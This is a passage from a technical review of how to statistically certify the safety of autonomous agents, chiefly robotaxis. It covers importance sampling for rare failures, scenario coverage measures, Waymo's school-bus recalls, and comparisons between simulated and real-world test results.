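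Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs. Adaptive stress testing made it fail in 91 per cent of runs, and the diffusion model in 67 per cent. But the diffusion model generated failures close to 88 per cent of the true failures, while adaptive stress testing did so for only 3 per cent. A high failure rate is therefore a poor guide to coverage, and can even be a sign that coverage is low.

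That comparison required a sample of true failures, which took two billion plain runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The check is possible only where plain sampling is feasible, and there the developer could have used plain sampling for the estimate as well. Turning the generated failures into an estimate also requires weighting them by using the probability of each one under the diffusion model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering a diffusion model towards failure can be treated exactly as importance sampling, although it too uses steering for falsification.

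Software agents built on language models can also fail rarely. They choose their outputs partly at random, so they may do something disastrous once in a hundred million attempts at the same task. To estimate how likely such an output is, Yang and colleagues alter the weights of a copy of the model until the output becomes common, then correct for the change using each output's probability under the original model. For some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to train the copy. With 128 samples from the smaller of their two models, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. That is impressive for so few samples, though a certifier would want a narrower range. Both models were small,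 and the researchers tested only events whose true probabilities they could establish independently.

### A thousandfold speed-up

Feng, Sun and colleagues made an earlier and bolder claim in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They reported testing driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic, without biasing the estimated crash rate. Michigan Engineering (2023), the publicity site of the university where they did much of the work, said the method would make testing "much cheaper".

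In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, traffic behaves like real traffic, except that at dangerous moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. They then give each resulting crash its importance weight. Ordinary training could not produce such a network, because crashes were so rare that almost none of the training data was useful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the time steps without danger, over 99 per cent of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

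On a simulated two-lane highway, their method estimated the crash rate to within 30 per cent in an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. On a model of a busy German roundabout, it was about 2,400 times faster. They also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and found the same rate for each type of crash, within the precision of the estimates.

Those plain runs also exposed a failure in one variant, whose network learned from data produced by its own current behaviour. The network caused more and more crashes during training, yet the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. Under-coverage would be expected to produce this pattern. Without the natural-traffic result, this variant might have looked like the more successful one.

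The 100,000-fold figure comes from test tracks, where a real Lincoln car running open-source driving software reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would take more than 20 million tests in natural traffic. That comparison can't be checked directly, because nobody can drive a real car through 20 million tests. The study also varied only the traffic and the road layout, not other conditions such as weather. Because the virtual traffic makes hostile moves only when a measure of danger is high, the method does not speed up the discovery of crashes that begin when nothing seems wrong, such as a car swerving away from a shadow on an empty road.

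### A commercial truck that plain testing could not crash

Three years later, researchers from Stanford and the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics wrote that methods for finding rare failures had still been tested almost exclusively on simple academic driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling on a commercial trucking planner. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

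A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1 per cent of plain runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours to simulate. After 1,000 training runs each, both search methods found collisions in 300 test runs.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions to measure |
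| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The diffusion model caused far fewer collisions than the stress-testing agent, but they were much more likely ones, by almost 1,400 in log-probability. That difference is very large, even though runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion failures as about as likely as ordinary runs. This somewhat overstates how likely the failures were, because they added up the errors over the whole length of an ordinary run but only up to the moment of impact in a run that crashed. The diffusion failures were also more varied, whereas the stress-testing agent tended to repeat one pattern.

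The diffusion model's 300 runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures. A certifier who counted all nine would overstate the number of planner failures.

Warner and colleagues used a noise model meant as an upper limit on a sensor's errors, rather than measurements from a real sensor. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, with a standard deviation of two metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They argue that a sensor meeting this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. This has the advantage that the result applies to a specification rather than to one piece of hardware. But the model treats the error at each moment as independent of the last, and real sensors can be wrong in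 the same direction for several seconds. Delecki and colleagues found that nearly constant errors in position and orientation made their lunar lander drift off its pad. A sensor with a small persistent bias could stay within the stated spread and still make some collisions much more likely than the model implies.

Warner and colleagues then looked for patterns in 300 failures produced by the stress-testing agent. They treated the errors in each run as a list of numbers and used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these lists varied most. Grouping the results gave three recurring patterns, which they call "eigenfailures". When they converted these back into sequences of errors and fed them to the planner, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. Errors in the other vehicle's distance along the road mattered more than errors in its sideways position, and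 the largest components fell just before impact, which suggests where engineers should look first.

This is more useful to an engineer than a list of 300 crashes, and a later section covers how a certifier could use it. But some of the pattern comes from the search method. A leftward error caused the cut-in collision, but the stress-testing agent also pushed the error rightward shortly before impact, apparently to collect more reward rather than because the collision required it. The first three components explained only 40 per cent of the variation in errors along the road, so the three patterns leave out a good deal. They also describe only the failures found by the less varied search method.

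The study covers one kind of manoeuvre, a cut-in, with small changes to its distance, and does not examine the gap between simulation and reality. The planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is not fully opaque, even though the tests treated it as if it were. Most importantly for certification, Warner and colleagues do not estimate a failure probability. The only bound from their results comes from the 2,000 plain runs, which put the collision rate for this cut-in, under this noise model, below about one in 670. The hundreds of collisions found by the searches show that the rate is above zero, but they do not tighten the bound.

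### What a guarantee has to assume

Ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate and an error bar, and the error bar can be badly wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for a finite number of runs. They draw a share α of the runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the natural distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

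*p̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*n*) + 7 ln(2/β)/[3(*n* − 1)(1 − α)],

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results, counting safe runs as zero. The formula assumes that the developer can calculate both distributions, that the runs are independent and that the checker recognises every failure. It does not assume that the suspected region contains all the failures. In a simulated quadrotor test, Dietrich and colleagues' suspected region did miss some, and a million runs still gave a limit of 0.0138 where the true value was about 0.0137. Plain sampling gave 0.0143.

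Both of their test systems failed about once in 100 runs, and the formula is much less helpful for rarer failures. At 95 per cent confidence, with the 15 per cent share they used for the quadrotor, the last term alone is about 10/*n*. A limit of one in a million would therefore take 10 million runs even if none failed, while plain sampling would take 3 million runs without a failure. With 900 runs, the limit could never be lower than about 1.1 per cent.

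A better formula might reduce the number of runs from 10 million towards 3 million, but hardly below that. The probabilities in any distribution add up to one, so a proposal that draws some scenarios more often than they occur must draw others less often. If the developer knows nothing about the policy, a failure region with a probability of one in a million could lie among the scenarios drawn less often, and it would take at least 3 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. Cutting 100 million runs to 900 therefore depends on knowing that the taxi never, or hardly ever, fails in the scenarios the proposal rarely draws.

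Other work from late 2026 runs into the same difficulty. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves exactly when the estimate converges on the true value. The condition concerns the ratio of a failure's probability among all true failures to its probability under the proposal. If failures are drawn at random as they really occur, the number of runs must be far larger than this ratio for nearly every failure drawn. In the example with the boxes, the ratio is 900,000 for nine failures out of ten, so 900 runs are far too few. But checking the condition requires knowing how the true failures are distributed, which the developer of an opaque policy does not know.

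*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. When the inputs follow bell curves, its method keeps the proposal from becoming so narrow that the variance of the estimate is infinite. They note that a finite variance does not ensure a stable estimate from a fixed number of runs, and the proposal that missed the boxes also had a finite variance.

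Arief and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming more about the system. They train a classifier to mark out a region containing every failure, then apply importance sampling to that whole region. This gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and a poor classifier makes the limit looser but not wrong. The method works only if a more extreme version of any failure is also a failure. That assumption is reasonable for the hand-written braking rule, since a car that cannot stop for a child 12 metres away will not stop for one at 8 metres. But a trained network might miss the child at 12 metres and recognise the one at 8, who fills more of the camera image. Somebody would have to show that the taxi's network never behaves like this before an authority could rely on the limit.

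## Whether the simulated situations match those the agent will meet

A failure probability depends on the distribution of scenarios used to calculate it. Suppose the robotaxi hits the child once in 10,000 encounters when the sun is low and once in 10 million otherwise. If the sun is low in 1 per cent of simulated encounters but 5 per cent of those in the city, the taxi fails about 1.1 times per million encounters in the simulator and about 5.1 times per million in the city. Sampling methods take the distribution as given, so an authority has to ask where the developer got it.

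### From an operating domain to a single test

The operational design domain sets the limits within which the agent is meant to operate. It can specify places, speeds, weather, traffic, times of day, and road features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 65 kilometres an hour, in anything short of heavy snow. A tester can infer from this that the simulation should include low sun and parked vans but not blizzards. The tester can't infer how often a child steps out between the vans, which can differ a good deal between two cities that fit the same description.

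*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels for describing what happens inside those limits. A functional scenario is described in ordinary words so that experts can discuss it, such as "a child steps out between parked vans". A logical scenario turns that description into parameters with ranges, so the child might start 8 to 40 metres ahead and move at 1 to 4 metres a second. Developers can also specify how likely the values are and how the parameters relate to each other. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, and only concrete scenarios can run as tests.

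Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios. Running each of them once for 20 seconds would take the 1,000 fast simulators from the earlier examples about 231 days. Adding an eleventh parameter with ten values would increase that to more than six years. Menzel and colleagues note that real scenarios need far more parameters than their illustrations do.

Random sampling avoids having to run every combination, and the 3/*n* limit is the same whether there are ten parameters or a thousand. But the developer has to draw the runs from the right joint distribution, which is hard to know with so many combinations. A full table of probabilities would have ten billion entries, nearly all of them without a recorded example.

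Treating the parameters as independent cuts this to a hundred numbers, but it can badly misestimate how often conditions occur together. Suppose it rains 10 per cent of the time and the road is wet 12 per cent of the time. A simulator that assumes independence would produce rain on a wet road only 1.2 per cent of the time, so most of its rain would fall on dry roads. In reality, the two occur together 10 per cent of the time, because rain wets the road.

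Testers who instead use a grid of values leave gaps between its points. They often assume that a slightly different scenario leads to a slightly different result. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues warn that this assumption is hard to justify for learned perception, which can misclassify an image after a minor change. The taxi may therefore fail between two grid points even if it passes at both.

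### Where scenarios come from

Recorded driving is the natural starting point because it shows how often events occur as well as what happens. Neurohr and colleagues point out that its users assume that everything that matters has left traces in the data and that the recording locations represent the domain. Recordings also contain the fewest examples of the events that matter most. If a child steps out between vans once in 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours of driving contain about ten such cases, hardly enough to learn how the children's speed, distance and clothing vary together.

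Crash reports contain many more of these events, but most describe crashes by human drivers, who get tired and look at their phones. A network may fail in situations where people do not.

Experts can write scenarios from traffic law, specifications and hazard analyses without waiting for the situations to occur. Neurohr and colleagues think systematic methods can control the gap between the scenarios experts list and those that matter, but cannot guarantee a complete list. Experts also cannot work through all the combinations, and their list does not include how often each scenario occurs unless someone adds that from data.

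Developers can also generate traffic with neural networks trained on recordings. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with a diffusion model of ordinary traffic and steer a few road users towards a collision, while penalising departures from normal behaviour. Compared with the best earlier methods, this improved the discovery of collisions by 9 per cent on one public driving dataset and by up to 21 per cent on another.

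The penalty keeps the traffic realistic, but also close to what the recordings already contain. Before it steers any candidate, the program discards those that are not in a drivable area with a clear lane. This is sensible for conflicts between cars, but it would presumably exclude a child waiting on the pavement between two vans.

### What coverage measures count

Developers use coverage measures to judge how much is missing from a scenario set. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, want a measure to be a percentage that testers can bring to 100 in practice. This rules out the distance driven and the number of scenarios, which have no upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

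They tried four measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings of cars and trucks at six places on German motorways. They treated almost 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and labelled them with 18 tags, such as a nearby vehicle's position or relative speed. Every category had at least ten scenarios for each tag, so tag coverage at that threshold was 100 per cent.

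However, only about 75 per cent of the recorded moments belonged to any scenario. In the rest, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues found that adding a category for moments with no vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100 per cent. The category may be reasonable, but it would raise coverage without adding any events to the data.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
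|---|---|---|
| Tags | Whether each category has enough scenarios with each tag | Combinations of tags, and anything without a tag |
| Time | The share of recorded moments that belong to a scenario | Events absent from the recordings |
| Actors | The share of relevant road users who take part in a scenario | Whether they took part while they were close to the car |
| Actors over time | How much of each road user's time near the car belongs to a scenario | Road users absent from the recordings |
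| Parameter values | The share of the chosen ranges that the scenarios fill | Parameters that nobody chose |

HighD has no pedestrians, yet the measures based on time and actors could still reach 100 per cent. The tag measure would reveal their absence only if the list of tags included "pedestrian". None of the five measures compares how often conditions occur in the scenario set with how often they occur on the road. A set could therefore have perfect coverage and still include low sun only a fifth as often as it occurs on the road, as in the opening example.

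### Road users who react

People in a recording reacted to whoever was driving at the time. If a developer replays the recording with the taxi in that driver's place, those people still follow their original paths. If the taxi brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The opposite error, in which the simulator misses a real danger, is worse for safety. For example, a recorded driver who slowed to let a polite human merge will also slow for a taxi that forces its way in.

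Simulators therefore need a model of how people react, and errors in that model directly affect the simulated failure rate. Suppose the taxi brakes fully from 50 kilometres an hour with a car 15 metres behind it, travelling at the same speed and with equally good brakes. The two collide if the driver behind takes more than 1.08 seconds to start braking, because the car behind travels 15 metres in that time. If one real driver in ten is slower than that, one such stop in ten ends in a rear-end crash. A model that gives every driver the average reaction time, say 0.9 seconds, predicts no crashes, while one that gives every driver 1.2 seconds predicts a crash at every such stop.

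A developer who trusted the 0.9-second model would conclude that braking hard for every plastic bag is harmless, and a taxi trained in that simulator would probably learn to do it. Drivers and pedestrians who deliberately adapt to robotaxis are a further complication, discussed in a later section.

### What engineers at one car maker use

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, May 2026) is a review that compares academic testing methods with practice at a long-established car maker. Four practitioners there proposed questions, and five, including one who had helped write the questions, rated the resulting 12. Two questions tied for the highest rating, at 4.4 out of 5. One was how testing has to change for end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data into a driving plan without the usual separately engineered stages. The other was how to argue that the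 testing of such a system is complete.

The researchers searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed these questions. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness. They then presented all 17 papers to 21 practitioners.

The company already used methods similar to subset simulation, though the practitioners saw the number of parameters as a serious limitation. They valued tests in which a crash is only just physically avoidable, because differences in performance are clearest there. Methods that freely alter scenarios were less practical, because many of the company's scenarios were still recordings that engineers could not fully search or modify. The practitioners were interested in methods that chain several generative models, but found them hard to fit into existing tools. They doubted that changes to individual pixels represent anything a real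 camera would record.

Work was under way to replace fixed scenarios with traffic that reacts. On completeness, the company was already using recorded driving to increase coverage, much as the one relevant paper proposed. But Song and colleagues conclude that nobody has settled what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it or how it relates to safety. These are the views of one company's staff, and only five people gave ratings. Still, they suggest that working engineers do not yet have a rule, based on the measures in the table, for when to stop testing.

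### Situations that nobody listed

Coverage is always the share of a list of situations that has been tested, and someone has to write that list. For an opaque policy, that person has to guess which features matter, because the network may respond to anything in the camera image. Practitioners in Song and colleagues' review had seen perception software partly or entirely miss pedestrians because of the colour of their clothes, for example when the clothes blended into the background.

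Suppose the simulator has twenty coats, none of them the same grey as the van behind the child. More runs will never reveal that the taxi misses a grey coat against a grey van, even if the tests cover 100 per cent of the available coats. Simulated driving samples only what somebody has built into the simulator or a generator has learned from data, while driving on real streets also samples objects and combinations that nobody has listed.

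The list also goes out of date. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and changes in how people drive around automated cars. They conclude that developers must monitor the cars for as long as they are in use and keep updating the scenarios.

The developer can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. The developer sorts *n* encounters into types, counts the types that have occurred exactly once and divides by *n*. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives this as the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type. The estimate works because an encounter taken out of the log and treated as the next to arrive would be new only if its type had occurred once. With 50 such types among 100,000 encounters, about one encounter in 2,000 should be new.

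The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to machine learning, treats the choice of types as a key step and says that they must capture the differences relevant to reliability. The chance of meeting a new type soon falls to almost nothing if "pedestrian ahead" is one type, but nearly every encounter is new if a type specifies the coat, the light and the background. Types should be divided by the differences that affect the policy's decisions, but nobody knows which differences those are when the policy is opaque.

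*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the relative error in an estimate of the missing mass may never shrink to zero, no matter how large the sample. Whether it does depends on how the probabilities of the rarest types decline.

A developer can also narrow the operational design domain to make the list of situations more believable. But somebody must know what to exclude, and the car must be able to avoid the excluded conditions or stop safely when it meets them.

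### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes one case in which a robotaxi came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a bus, close to children getting off.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. Its software was already designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and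 of no collisions. It installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

Testing is unlikely to have missed this because of too few runs. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Even at 9,000 a week, 12 citations in seven weeks would be about one in 5,400 encounters, and the true failure rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. About 16,000 representative runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of including such a failure. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 fast simulators could finish them in about half a minute. If Waymo ran that many, then either the simulated encounters differed from real ones in a way that affected the new software, or the checker did not count passing a bus as a failure.

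A Good–Turing estimate would not have given a warning either, because it measures how often new situations arise. Stopped school buses were a familiar type of encounter, and Waymo says that the fault appeared only with the new release.

Waymo learned from the incidents, but its first fix was not enough. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. To reproduce this incident, a simulator would have to include human drivers who break the law and remote staff who make mistakes.

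In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, saying most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). That does not prove the fix had no effect, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

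Koopman, who has worked on autonomous-vehicle safety for about 30 years, argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain as soon as the failures became clear. Koopman also doubted Waymo's explanation, because many videos showed cars that never visibly slowed down. If that explanation was incomplete, new test scenarios based on it would have been incomplete too. Waymo could have restricted the domain without having the right explanation. School districts publish their stops and times, and Koopman suggested avoiding those places or not driving during those hours. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, but it declined.

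Waymo has since restricted the domain in response to other failures. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 after cars drove into standing water on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent remedy. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

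Even so, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then ended freeway trips nationwide. A car can use its map to stay off freeways without recognising a closed lane. A stopped school bus is harder to avoid because it can appear on almost any street, though published bus timetables would help.

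## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

Even a campaign with the right encounters in the right proportions can mislead, because a taxi that stops in time for every simulated child may stop too late for a real one. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent behaves in a simulator and in the matching real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can spoil a test. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, which can put an unsafe car on the street. Other errors waste engineers' time with false alarms, which are failures that would never happen on the road.

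### What makes a simulator credible

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that the program solves its model correctly, and validate it by checking that the model describes the real situation accurately. A program could compute stopping distances without bugs and still be wrong about wet roads because somebody entered the grip of dry asphalt. In *Twins, pyramids and environments*, Wright, Khatry and colleagues (2026) at Britain's National Physical Laboratory add uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far the results may be from the truth. They expect regulators to make manufacturers supply this evidence, because regulators are unlikely to have the capacity or software to examine every model themselves.

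Simulator credibility is documented evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for the way its results will be used. A simulator can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another. For example, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests. Engineers can learn a good deal from such a test about how a car steers and brakes, but not whether it would have detected a child.

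### Errors in sensors, physics and behaviour

Sensor errors affect what the taxi detects. Rain, for example, scatters the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance. A simulated van may need a realistic radar reflection as well as a realistic colour. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that real and synthetic images can look alike and still produce different responses inside a network. An engineer therefore cannot judge by eye whether the rendering is good enough for a trained policy.

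Physics errors affect how the taxi moves. Suppose the simulated taxi can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a wet road, but the real road allows only 5. From 50 kilometres an hour, the simulated taxi stops in 13.8 metres and the real one in 19.3. If the child is 16 metres ahead when braking starts, the simulated taxi stops two metres short and the real one hits the child at about 21 kilometres an hour.

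Behaviour errors are mistakes in how the simulator models other people on the road, such as the reaction time of the driver behind the taxi, which decides whether a hard stop ends in a crash. The taxi's own software may also behave differently if the simulator runs it on a faster or slower computer than the one in the car.

A simulation error matters to a certifier only if it changes what the taxi does and, in turn, the result. Few researchers have checked for this. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They call for researchers to pair simulated runs with real ones and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

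### The same test on a real track

In an early experiment, described in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, both in the copy and in a real Lincoln on the track. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

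About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy, and made 23 runs. In simulation, two of the seven were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe tests, and two were safe and surrounded by other safe tests.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

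Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. In one of the runs that were unsafe in both, the car hit the dummy.

For certification, the figure for safe runs matters more. With one mismatch in 15 runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 28 per cent, and that is optimistic because the runs repeat only five tests. The mismatch was also large. The simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres. The simulated clearance did not indicate a problem, since it was larger than in one of the two supposedly robust tests.

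Some of the difference came from the track equipment, because staff had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the actual movements in four of the runs and simulated them again. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. The real and simulated cars still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds.

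A bound on this deviation would let an engineer extend a guarantee from the simulator to the road. Leaving timing aside, if the paths never differed by more than 5 metres, a simulated clearance of 7.5 metres would ensure a real one of at least 2.5 metres. All seven tests had simulated clearances below 6 metres, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees by itself. The software dates from January 2019, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's simulators.

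### Simulators that disagree

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a pedestrian-warning system for drivers in both. They kept the scene as simple as they could, with one car and one pedestrian on a straight road. In each simulator, a search program found 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

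Of the 229 scenarios found unsafe in PreScan, only 78, or 34 per cent, were also unsafe when rerun in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212, or 90 per cent, were also unsafe in PreScan. In most of the PreScan scenarios that became safe in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, although they started with the same positions and speeds. In 38 scenarios, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues point to differences in how the simulators model motion and sensors. The only general rule that held in both simulators was that the system fails when the car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour or more.

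The search favoured borderline dangerous scenarios, where small differences matter most, so the simulators would probably disagree less on a random sample of encounters. But a developer with only one of these simulators would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Some researchers run each test in several simulators and prioritize results on which the simulators agree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either did alone. But those failures occurred in a third simulation, a virtual copy of a small-scale car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that agreement also makes a result less likely to be a fluke of one run. Agreement does not rule out errors that the simulators share. If both give wet asphalt too much grip, both can show the taxi stopping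 in time when a real one would not.

Identical runs of a simulated test can also sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and engineers call such a test flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 per cent of its driving tests were flaky, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a later study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes including programs running in parallel, a neural controller that takes longer on some runs than on others, and delays in the messages between programs.

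A simulator should include some randomness, because real pedestrians and tyres vary, but its results should not depend on how busy the computer is. Discarding flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail, is risky because they probably lie near the limit of what the taxi can handle. A scenario that fails one time in five will pass a single run 80 per cent of the time, so developers have to repeat runs to find the failure.

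### What the newest robot experiments compare

The newest paired results come from robot arms, which are much cheaper to test than cars. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated performance for 22 combinations of robot and task, including sorting objects, passing them from hand to hand and handling clothes. Each trained policy ran equally often in reality and in simulation, with matching layouts, and was scored from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress. Across the 22 combinations, the average real and simulated scores differed by a mean of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.11, and their correlation was 0.97.

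For 14 of the combinations, they also measured how the real hardware responds to commands and adjusted the simulator to match. This reduced the average error from 0.055 to 0.044, although the error on one task increased.

Accuracy depends heavily on how carefully the simulated scene is built. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, built two simulations of the same two-armed robot. For one, they measured each object's size against a printed board and estimated its weight and friction. For the other, they used an open-source recipe that sets sizes by eye and leaves the physics at default values. The recipe also filled in the hollow of a bowl. They compared both versions with the same 200 real trials, covering two policies and five tasks. The careful version differed from the real score by 7 percentage points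 on average, and the default version by 17.5. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.51, but with only ten averages to compare, chance could explain the difference between them.

Verma and colleagues work for Kaedim, which developed the better version's software. Kaedim also paid for the real trials, but another company, Robocurve, ran and graded them.

These correlations compare averages, but a certifier needs to know about individual failures. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials both in simulation and in reality, the averages match whether the same ten trials failed each time or two different sets of ten did. Verma and colleagues also checked how far the robot got before it stopped. Even in the careful version, about 42 per cent of the simulated trials would have had to stop at a different stage to match the real ones. Chance explains some of this mismatch, since there were only 20 trials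 on each side of a comparison.

In one of their tasks, simulation made a policy look more reliable than it was. The policy had to stack a red block on a blue one, and it scored zero in 13 of 20 trials on the real robot but in none of 40 simulated trials, 20 in each version of the simulation. The researchers varied the friction of the fingers, the camera exposure and the controller settings, but could not close the gap. They suspect that the simulated arm responds differently to commands, an error that both versions share.

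### Simulators that are themselves trained networks

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that uses a trained network to generate the camera images and lidar readings a car would receive. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating scenes a user can move through. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model can produce elephants on the road, tornadoes and flooded streets. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said it lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed. The British company Wayve has also built a series of generative driving models, called GAIA.

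Models like these partly solve the problem of situations that nobody has built into the simulator. An engineer can ask for a child in a grey coat in front of a grey van without modelling the coat or the van by hand.

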